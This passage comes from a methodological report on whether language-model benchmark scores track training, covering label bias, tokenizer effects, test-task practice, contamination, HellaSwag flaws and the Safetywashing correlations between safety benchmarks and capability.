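Developers can reduce the harm either way. Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B on a final 50 billion tokens with a method that favors low curvature, and fine-tuning it on math problems then caused 31 percent less forgetting. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also helped in their smaller models, even where these settings made the base model worse. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters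 small.

A developer who sees scores fall in fine-tuned copies of successive checkpoints should run the same test on the base checkpoints. If the base checkpoints' scores are rising, the cause is either the fine-tuning or the model's sensitivity to it.

### Checking whether a decline is real

The Portuguese benchmark PT Hate Speech is worth checking further. The smallest Tucano model's scores on it had a correlation of −0.75 with the number of training tokens, and Corrêa and colleagues describe such declines in their small models as inverse scaling. With about 16 checkpoints, the usual 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.40. If the errors of neighboring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from −0.98 to 0.30, which includes zero.

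The decline disappeared in the larger Tucano models, whereas the clear declines in Pythia were steeper in larger models. No explanation has been established yet, but four checks could narrow down the cause.

If the correlation changes sign when the run is repeated with other seeds, the decline was an accident of one run. The smallest Tucano model took 1.8 days to train on eight graphics processors, so a few repeats are practical. Averaging neighboring checkpoints also reduces noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, an apparent gain of 2.93 points on a grammar test at one checkpoint became a loss of 0.28 when averaged over six.

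**Counting the predicted labels at each checkpoint can show whether a score fell because the model drifted towards one label.** The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that leans towards one word scores near 100 or near 0 percent whatever its logical ability. PT Hate Speech, like HateBR, uses macro F1, so a drift towards one label can lower its score without any loss of ability. Its chance level of 47.9 percent is consistent with a split of about 30 to 70 percent between the two classes. With that split, a model that always gave the rarer label would score 23 percent, and one that always gave the more common label would score 41 percent. A model that went from guessing at random to always giving the more common label would therefore lose macro F1 even though its accuracy rose from 50 to 70 percent. The count should also include answers with no valid label.

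The prompt for PT Hate Speech contains 25 solved examples. A developer can reverse the order of these examples and of the labels in any instruction, then rerun the checkpoints. If many predictions switch, the model is responding to position. On Repetitive Algebra, another contest task, McKenzie and colleagues found that larger models tended to favour the most recent answer in the prompt.

**Rescore with probabilities.** For each comment, the developer subtracts the log-probability of the harmless label from that of the hateful label to get a score s. The useful summary is how often a hateful comment gets a higher score than a harmless one:

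$$A = P(s_{\text{hateful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

A value of 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart. If every comment follows the same solved examples, a general preference for one label adds the same amount to every s and leaves A unchanged.

| Result for PT Hate Speech | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The trend changes direction between seeds | Noise or a slow drift within one run |
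| One label takes over and A stays level | Label bias, with no loss of ability |
| Predictions switch when the order is reversed | Sensitivity to position in the prompt |
| A falls towards 0.5 in several seeds and both orders | A real loss of ability to recognize hate speech |
| A falls well below 0.5 in several seeds and both orders | The model has learned a distinction that runs against the labels, as with a distractor task |

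## Checking the token count and the model's exposure to the test

Every trend so far shows how a score changes with the number of training tokens, so an error in that number can make a sound benchmark look flat. A score can also rise because the training text resembled the test, even though the model's general ability hardly changed. A developer should check for both problems before judging the benchmark.

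### Why equal token counts can mean unequal training

A token count includes every pass over the same text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used about 400 training runs to estimate how much repeated text is worth. If a model reads U different tokens and then repeats them R times, the number of new tokens that would lower the loss equally is roughly

$$D_{\text{effective}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 15$$

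The largest Tucano model trained on its 129 billion tokens four times, so R is 3 and the effective count is about 480 billion. That is only 7 percent below the official 515 billion, too small a difference to explain flat exam scores. After 40 passes, the effective count would be about 1.9 trillion, compared with an official count of 5.2 trillion.

Differences between tokenizers also distort the count. Corrêa and colleagues ran eight models' tokenizers on 600,000 words of Portuguese and on 600,000 words of mixed Portuguese, English and program code. The last column below shows how much text 500 billion tokens would represent, based on their Portuguese results.

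| Tokenizer | Tokens per word, Portuguese | Tokens per word, mixed text | Portuguese words in 500 billion tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano 2 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 331 |
| SmolLM3 | 1.91 | 1.59 | 261 |
| Qwen3 | 1.93 | 1.60 | 260 |
| Curió-1.1B | 2.17 | 1.84 | 230 |
| Granite 3.3 | 2.29 | 1.91 | 219 |

With the Tucano 2 tokenizer, 500 billion tokens hold about one and a half times as much Portuguese text as with Granite's. The correction for this difference depends on the language. SmolLM3's tokenizer uses 27 percent more tokens than Tucano 2's on Portuguese but only 7 percent more on the mixed text.

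Even specialists can confuse tokens with words. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that training on 500 billion tokens takes about 30 percent less computation with their tokenizer than with Qwen3's, but their published figures match their formula only if the 500 billion are words. For 500 billion tokens, the formula gives a saving of about 9 percent, all of it from their tokenizer's smaller vocabulary.

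### The effect of text quality

The choice of text can matter more than either of these. Corrêa and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 46 billion tokens each, changing only the text. They had a language model grade 700,000 documents from their web collection on a five-point scale for usefulness in school teaching, then trained a small classifier to grade the rest. Documents with at least three points counted as educational and made up 37 percent of the tokens. They also used 9.3 billion tokens of synthetic text. One model was trained only on this text, repeated about five times.

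The last column averages the scores after rescaling each one so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. Global PIQA tests practical everyday knowledge.

| Training text | ARC-Challenge | CALAME-PT | Global PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational | 32.8 | 57.9 | 82 | 44.9 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Half educational, half synthetic | 34.4 | 57.9 | 75 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 37.5 |
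| Synthetic | 32.6 | 56.1 | 72 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Non-educational | 25.6 | 56.5 | 65 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 28.1 |
| For comparison: the 2.4-billion-parameter Tucano, 515 billion tokens | 30.4 | 50.3 | 73 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 33.6 |

The four new models had the same architecture, settings and token count, so the 11-point gap between educational and non-educational text is good evidence that text quality matters. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because Corrêa and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture. Global PIQA also accounts for 60 percent of the gap, and its scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test has only about 100 questions. Without Global PIQA, the gap shrinks to 5.6 points and the half-synthetic mixture ranks first.

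The effect of the training text differs between benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on non-educational text scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a developer using that text might have concluded that the test was too hard for a model of this size. On CALAME-PT, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the choice of text made almost no difference.

The older Tucano model used about 18 times as much computation as the model trained on educational text but had a lower average score, although it remained ahead on HellaSwag. This comparison is less controlled, and the difference can't be attributed to better text alone, because the new models also had a different tokenizer, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a learning rate that fell to zero.

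The language of the training text also matters. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B averaged 28.3 on these Portuguese tests after training on 9 trillion tokens, about the same as the new model trained on 46 billion tokens of non-educational Portuguese, presumably because little of Llama's training text was Portuguese.

Patel and Han (2026) give a broader estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined model recipes with public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about a fortieth of the computation of each 46-billion-token Portuguese run, so the factors may differ for large models.

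### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss figures show how much can change between models of different years. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses on the company's own code that Pachocki published in November 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that.

More tokens alone are an unlikely explanation. Suppose that limited data adds 0.3 to a model's loss and the exponent β in the scaling law is also 0.3. Lowering the loss by 0.022 then takes about 30 percent more tokens, while lowering it by 0.156 takes almost 12 times the original number. These constants are invented, but any law with diminishing returns gives a similar contrast. Larger models, better text or better training methods probably contributed.

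The published data are not enough to separate these causes. The chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggests a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and moved on to larger training runs. That fits the timing, but gw presents it as the default explanation and does not claim that it is definitely true.

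*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the measurement uses a small sample of code and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer split the code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. This difference would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The GPT-4o tokenizer change would not explain the acceleration in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

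Token count is a reasonable scale for a benchmark curve within one training run on one mixture of text, but models from different years can learn very different amounts from the same number of tokens.

### Better measures of training

Several other measures correct some of these faults:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | About 6ND operations, for N parameters and D tokens | Repetition, text quality and differences between tokenizers |
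| Effective tokens | The formula for repeated text | Text quality and differences between tokenizers |
| Bytes of different text | Count the text before splitting it into tokens | Text quality and the limited value of repeats |
| Loss on held-out text | Test each checkpoint on text that was not in its training data | Skills that this text does not require, and most gains from reinforcement learning |

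Computation is useful for comparing models of different sizes. Within a single run, it is proportional to the token count, so plotting scores against computation instead of tokens doesn't change the shape of the curve.

Held-out loss is the best choice for most purposes because it measures what the model learned from its text. It should be in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token in bits} \times \text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

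Suppose model A splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with a loss of 2.4 bits each, and model B splits it into 300 tokens with a loss of 2.1 bits each. B has the lower loss per token, but its loss per byte is 0.63 bits and A's is 0.60, so A predicts the text better.

The text must be new to the models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) collected Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange posts and scientific papers, all from 2025, to test models released earlier. The model rankings on these three kinds of text had an average Kendall correlation of 0.76, so two rankings agreed on the order of about 88 percent of model pairs on average. The choice of text therefore matters somewhat, and using several kinds is safer, including text in the benchmark's own language.

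A developer with a flat benchmark curve can plot held-out loss for the same checkpoints. If the loss has also stopped falling, the model learned little from the additional tokens, which explains the flat score. If the loss is still falling, the flat score has another cause.

Held-out loss is less suitable for finished assistants. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined reasoning models with downloadable weights, using a combined capability score from Epoch AI. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast over time as it did for the best of these reasoning models overall (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). Much of the progress therefore came after pretraining.

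### Practice on the test's task

Scores can also rise because a model has practiced the kind of task in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text and choosing a mixture of text because it gives good benchmark scores. They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

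They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Qwen's developers, for example, included instruction data in pretraining, and Llama 3's developers chose their text mixture with the help of benchmark results. The researchers then fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta I + r + \varepsilon$$

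Here A is accuracy, C is training computation, r is the chance level and ε is random error. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches c_e and then rises with slope α. I is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation.

The newer models' advantage was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math exercises for GSM8K. Afterward, the advantage was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had some.

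Two further experiments support this explanation:

- **Creating the gap.** The researchers gave practice material to some of the older models only. This produced a gap of similar size, and giving all the models more practice removed it.
- **Changing the format.** Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze format. When the researchers rewrote the questions in the letter-choice format, a large advantage appeared. On MMLU, switching from letters to cloze made the advantage disappear.

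The second experiment is especially convincing for multiple-choice tests because the questions stay the same. The newer models were better at choosing letters but did not clearly know more. The case is weaker for GSM8K because working through 600,000 math exercises may teach a model some mathematics. Equal scores afterwards therefore do not show that the original 19-point gap came only from familiarity with the task.

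Equal scores at equal computation may also hide some real progress. Many newer models are small and trained on far more tokens than is efficient for their size, which should put them at a disadvantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues find it noteworthy that these models kept up with older, larger ones.

Practice can also make a trend appear where there was none. All the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, so the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. After equal practice, their scores rose with computation at about the same rate as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Without practice, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations, roughly the computation used to train Pythia-6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, close to the computation used to train Pythia-410M.

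Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that models trained on "higher quality" text often score well partly because that text contains more material resembling the tests. The synthetic Portuguese text was designed to include many multiple-choice questions, and school material may contain exercises like those in ARC-Challenge. Patel and Han measured their twelvefold gain mostly on multiple-choice questions, so part of it could also come from practice. Fine-tuning the models from both studies on the same practice questions would show how much of the advantage remains.

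### Ranking models after equal preparation

Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, for five passes at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They compared the model rankings from different benchmarks using Kendall's τ.

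| Comparison | Average τ without preparation | Average τ with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Between NQ-Open, a free-answer knowledge test, and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Between a benchmark and perplexity on new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

An increase from 0.52 to 0.76 means that two benchmarks rank about 88 percent of model pairs in the same order, up from 76 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained 86 percent of the variation in scores after preparation, up from 70 percent before.

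Even before fine-tuning, perplexity ranked base models much as the benchmarks did after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The agreement was weaker for models already trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51), because that training tends to improve benchmark scores while making ordinary text harder to predict.

The result for base models partly addresses the concern of Patel and Han, who avoided comparing losses because their models were trained on different text. But the models that Zhang and colleagues tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ greatly in size are easier to rank than models of the same size trained on different text mixtures.

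The choice of benchmarks may also have raised the agreement. Zhang and colleagues dropped six tests on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They kept only two free-answer tests, because the others took a lot of compute to run and were too hard for small models. Their results are therefore less informative about the Portuguese suite, whose nine original tests all use free answers.

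The method can still help with a single training run. A developer fine-tunes a copy of each checkpoint on the same practice questions and plots the new scores. The MMLU practice set has about 30 million tokens, so three passes for each of 16 checkpoints take about 1.4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the smallest Tucano run. Several of the Portuguese tests already have suitable practice material because they began as datasets for models trained separately on each task. If scores rise from checkpoint to checkpoint only after practice, pretraining was improving the model, but the original test setup did not show it. If they fall, one possible reason is that long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune, as Springer and colleagues found.

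### Were the Llama-based models overfitted?

The Tucano developers suspected that the Llama-based models scored well on the exams because of luck or overfitting. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call overfitting to the style of a test "training on the test task", and their results make it plausible here. They consider it reasonable to assume that Llama 2's web text contained more test-like material than Pythia's, and Llama 2's advantage over Pythia disappeared after both models had equal practice on the test task.

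The difference in training computation is a simpler explanation for much of Llama's lead over Tucano. Llama-2-7b trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²² operations. The largest Tucano model used about 7 × 10²¹, less than a tenth as much. For older models without extra practice, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²², which lies between the two. Llama could therefore be expected to beat chance on such questions even without special exposure to exams, while Tucano did not.

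That threshold comes from English questions in the letter-choice format, so it is only a rough guide to Portuguese exams with free answers. The 0.6-billion-parameter Tucano 2 model adds some evidence, since it stayed near chance on hard tests despite many practice questions. Overfitting may have contributed to Llama's lead, but these results can be explained without it.

A direct check would be to fine-tune Llama-2-7b and the largest Tucano model on the same past exam questions, then test both on other exams. If the gap between their scores nearly closed, the likely cause would be unequal earlier training on such questions. If the gap stayed about as large as expected from the difference in computation, there would be little reason to suspect that earlier exposure to exam questions had inflated the Llama models' scores.

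### Contamination

Contamination means that the benchmark's own questions or answers appear in the training text. A contaminated model can reproduce memorized answers and may fail on new questions of the same kind, while a model trained only on other examples of the task should do well on new questions too.

The format experiment suggests that contamination was not the main reason for the newer models' advantage. If those models had memorized the answers to ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they would probably have done better in the cloze format too. This does not rule out contamination in individual models.

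Developers who have the training text can search it for the test questions. Corrêa and colleagues searched their synthetic text for sequences of 8 to 32 tokens that also occurred in a benchmark, allowing for small changes such as different punctuation. They write that they removed the samples that did not match, but they presumably meant those that did.

With a minimum length of eight tokens, or about five Portuguese words, common exam phrases will match by accident, but a search for long sequences misses reworded questions. Four of the fourteen Tucano benchmarks are machine translations, and a search for the Portuguese wording would also miss their English originals.

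Without the training text, the evidence is indirect. Researchers can ask a model to reproduce a question or its solution from memory, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. They can also compare scores on questions published before and after the model's training. ENEM, the Brazilian school exam, suits this check because it takes place every year. Some years are harder than others, so the comparison should include a model that was trained before any of the exams appeared. Finally, researchers can reword the questions or reorder the answers and see whether the score drops.

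The two causes should leave different patterns:

| Check | Expected after practice on the task | Expected after contamination |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | The advantage remains | The advantage largely disappears |
| The same questions in an unfamiliar format | The advantage shrinks | Some of the advantage remains |
| Reworded questions in the same format | Little change | The score drops |
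| Equal practice for all models | The advantage disappears | Much of the advantage remains |

Real cases can combine the two patterns, and a model that memorized only a few questions may show neither clearly. Checking individual answers can show whether a rise comes mainly from questions for which the search found a match. If it does, the developer should remove those questions and recalculate the whole curve.

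## What a missing trend says about validity

When ten of the fourteen Portuguese benchmarks showed no consistent rise, Corrêa and colleagues questioned whether those tests were valid. A flat curve alone does not support that conclusion. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The benchmark measures a certain ability.
2. That ability grows over this range of tokens in a model of this size.
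3. The score can register the growth.
4. The token count is a fair measure of training.

If all four are true, the score should rise as the model trains on more tokens. If it does not rise, at least one of them is false, but the curve does not show which. A developer therefore has to test the other three before concluding that the first is false.

| Premise | How it can fail | Checks |
|---|---|---|
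| The ability grows | The model is too small, it learned the skill before the first checkpoint, or its text does not teach the skill | Run a larger or longer-trained model, or another test of the same ability |
| The score can register growth | Noise, an unfamiliar answer format, scores stuck at chance or at the ceiling, a drift towards one label | Compute an interval for the gain, rescore with probabilities, switch to the cloze format, count the predicted labels |
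| Tokens measure training fairly | Heavy repetition, a change in the text mixture | Plot held-out loss for the same checkpoints |

GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, shows that a sound test can lack a trend. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call it "generally valid" for measuring performance on such problems. Yet none of the 28 small models that Du and colleagues trained on up to 500 billion tokens scored clearly above zero.

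How strongly a missing trend counts against a benchmark depends on how well the developer has checked the other premises. Let v be the probability that the benchmark is valid, h the probability that the other three premises all hold, and m the probability that an invalid benchmark shows no trend. If a valid benchmark shows a trend exactly when the other premises hold, then

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{no trend}) = \frac{v(1-h)}{v(1-h)+(1-v)m}$$

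Suppose v is 0.8 and m is 0.7. If h is 0.5, a missing trend lowers the probability that the benchmark is valid from 80 to 74 percent. If careful checks have raised h to 0.95, a missing trend lowers that probability to 22 percent.

Among the Portuguese tests, the strongest case for invalidity is FAQUAD NLI, which asks whether one text supports another. SmolLM3-3B's scores on it were above chance from the first checkpoint and stayed flat and steady, so noise, excessive difficulty and a misleading token count are unlikely explanations. The model may have learned what it could of this skill early on. Scores on ASSIN2 RTE, a test of a similar skill, rose over the same run, which suggests there was more to learn. But that trend nearly disappeared in the letter-choice format, so these results don't establish that FAQUAD NLI is invalid.

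### What construct validity requires

Comparing a test with other tests is a standard way to judge its construct validity. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the concept in 1955 for constructs, which are traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that any single measurement of a construct contains error, for example from a confusingly worded question. Researchers therefore look at how several measurements relate to each other.

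In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two patterns to look for. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent evidence), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant evidence). They proposed measuring several constructs with several methods each and comparing all the correlations. The following invented example uses two abilities, school science and reading, and two answer formats:

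| Pair of tests | What they share | Correlation if the tests are valid | Correlation if format dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science in cloze format, science with letters | Ability | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Science with letters, reading with letters | Format | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Science in cloze format, reading with letters | Neither | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the last column, a model's score depends more on whether it can choose letters than on what it knows about science.

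Samuel Messick later treated construct validity as an overall judgment that draws on many kinds of evidence, including the consequences of using a test. Bean and colleagues list several, such as whether the questions cover all important parts of the ability and whether scores predict later performance. A score that rises with training tokens resembles convergent evidence, because it moves with something that should improve the ability. The rise provides no discriminant evidence, since more training improves many abilities at once.

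Few benchmark developers report much evidence of either kind. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They found that:

- 78.2 percent defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 percent compared their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities.
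- 21.1 percent required a special output format, which can be difficult in itself.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are approximate. Two people independently reviewed 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review ends with eight recommendations, none of which requires scores to rise with training. They include defining the ability precisely, testing format skills separately and analyzing errors.

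### Do benchmarks measure separate abilities?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They excluded eight because of saturation or formatting problems and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

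Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers checked this result on individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model with a single shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then tested how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. They measured accuracy by the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one. Separate abilities raised that chance by only 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can find differences where they exist, since the gain was 0.062 when a test of refusing harmful requests was paired with a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

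Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of a shared score format and a shared concept together. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138).

A good test can still show weak agreement because, as Desai and colleagues point out, some useful measures combine things that need not go together. The Apgar score, for example, adds up five separate signs of a newborn's health. Strong agreement is also hard to interpret. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models do better on most tests, which makes those tests agree even if they require different skills.

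Kearns estimated how much model size contributes to the agreement between tasks, using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks from the BBH collection. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and removing the effect of parameter count reduced it to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the agreement, but much of it remains.

Kearns argues that the "general ability" found in earlier studies is a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72 percent of the variation that the tasks share. When the analysis included parameter count and an S-shaped relation between ability and score, the largest factor explained only 41 percent. But an analysis with the S-shaped relation alone gave almost the same result, so that relation, rather than parameter count, seems to explain the drop.

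Fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own practice questions also fails to separate the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the average Kendall correlation between the two math benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.55 to 0.84, but benchmarks from different subject areas often agreed nearly as well as those from the same area. For Qwen models alone, a single factor then explained 93 percent of the variation in scores. The fine-tuning makes it easier to identify the better model overall, but it provides little evidence that a math test measures mathematics in particular.

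### Benchmarks that rise for the wrong reason

A score that rises with more training tokens may also show little more than that training is working. The clearest examples are CALAME-PT and LAMBADA, which test next-word prediction. LAMBADA uses passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from its final sentence, so it emphasizes the use of earlier context. Even so, a rising score on either benchmark mostly confirms that the model is getting better at predicting text, and is weak evidence that it can reason or apply knowledge.

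HellaSwag is a more serious case. Its scores rose steadily in every Tucano model, and Madaan and colleagues measured a monotonicity of 0.99. *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, describes it as a test of commonsense inference. A model reads the beginning of a scene, such as a woman chasing a dog to give it a bath, and chooses what happens next from four options. The wrong endings are supposed to fit the topic but make no sense as a continuation. The benchmark replaced an earlier one, SWAG, on which the BERT model soon scored over 86 percent, close to the human score of 88. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already examined whether high scores on SWAG showed any common sense.

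*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) used a language model to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions, and had people check a sample of its judgments. The model flagged language errors in 30.9 percent of the question texts and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6 percent of the questions. In 85.1 percent of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible, such as a recommendation for a car seat made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". In 8.0 percent, more than one ending was acceptable.

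With HellaSwag's question text removed and only the four endings left, about 68 percent of the models' predictions stayed the same on average. All ten models compared answered the same 18 percent of questions correctly without seeing them. Replacing the text with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave similar results. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, because many of the unchanged predictions were wrong, and questions that closely resembled HellaSwag's training set were no more likely to keep the same prediction.

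An unchanged prediction does not prove that the question text is irrelevant. The right ending can be the most plausible one both on its own and after the question. The difference in accuracy is more informative, and it follows from the paper's figures:

| Model | Accuracy with the question (%) | Accuracy without it (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46 | 37 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 15 |
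| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 62 | 22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 | 22 |

From Pythia 1B to OLMo 2 32B, accuracy rises by 41 points with the question and by 28 without it. About two thirds of the improvement remains when the models aren't shown the situation they are supposed to reason about. The rest may reflect common sense, since stronger models benefit more from the question. These are finished models from different developers, so the shares could differ within a single training run. A developer can measure those shares by running each checkpoint with and without the question text.

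The smooth trend probably comes from how the benchmark was made. The correct endings come from existing texts, while an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. As a model gets better at predicting human text, it should assign lower probability to the machine-written endings, whether or not it has common sense. The length of the endings also affects scores. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72 percent when the correct ending was the longest and 59 percent otherwise.

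WinoGrande, the pronoun test, has noisy scores that often rise slowly or unevenly, but its answer options are single words that don't reveal the answer without the sentence. When Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B without the question text, it scored 49.8 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50, and 64.6 percent on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25. A developer who selected benchmarks only for a clean trend would therefore prefer HellaSwag, even though models can partly solve it without reading the question.

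### When a rise is a warning

Some benchmarks are meant to measure something other than general capability. If their scores rise whenever a model gets larger or trains longer, a developer can present capability gains as progress on safety. *Safetywashing*, named after this practice, measured how many safety benchmarks can be misused this way.

The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. They standardized the results on each benchmark and added them up with weights:

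$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here z is model i's standardized result on benchmark j. The weights w are those of the first principal component, the combination that captures the most variation between models, which was 70.8 percent. The researchers then computed the Spearman correlation of each safety benchmark with this score and, for models where they could estimate it, with training computation. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to get safer scores.

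| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
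| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, a component that captures 70.8 percent of the variation typically correlates at about 0.84 with the benchmarks that went into it. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore follow general capability almost as closely as an ordinary capability test does. The paper concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability, and describes some as cases of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because their names do.

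The choice of metric can create the link. The Brier score, for example, also serves as a test of whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. For a single stated confidence c in each answer, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\left[(a_c-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[a_c(1-a_c)\right]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}$$

where a_c is the share of answers with confidence c that are correct. Suppose one model always states 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while another always states 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The better score reflects only the first model's higher accuracy. On MMLU questions, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models, while the calibration error alone had a correlation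 of only 0.201.

These correlations alone don't show whether a benchmark is valid. A valid safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability, because some safety properties depend on capability. For example, a model cannot recognize a moral norm that it doesn't understand. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation, as the paper acknowledges.

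The paper's count also depends on which benchmarks it classes as safety benchmarks. It includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions meant partly for experiments on how people can supervise models that know more than their supervisors. A model's score on those questions predictably reflects its capability.

Finally, 26 models is a small sample. The paper treats a correlation below 0.4 as low, but the 95% confidence interval for a measured value of 0.4, using the Fisher transformation, runs from about 0.01 to 0.68. Several of the models also come from the same developers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

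### Later tests of the link between safety and capability

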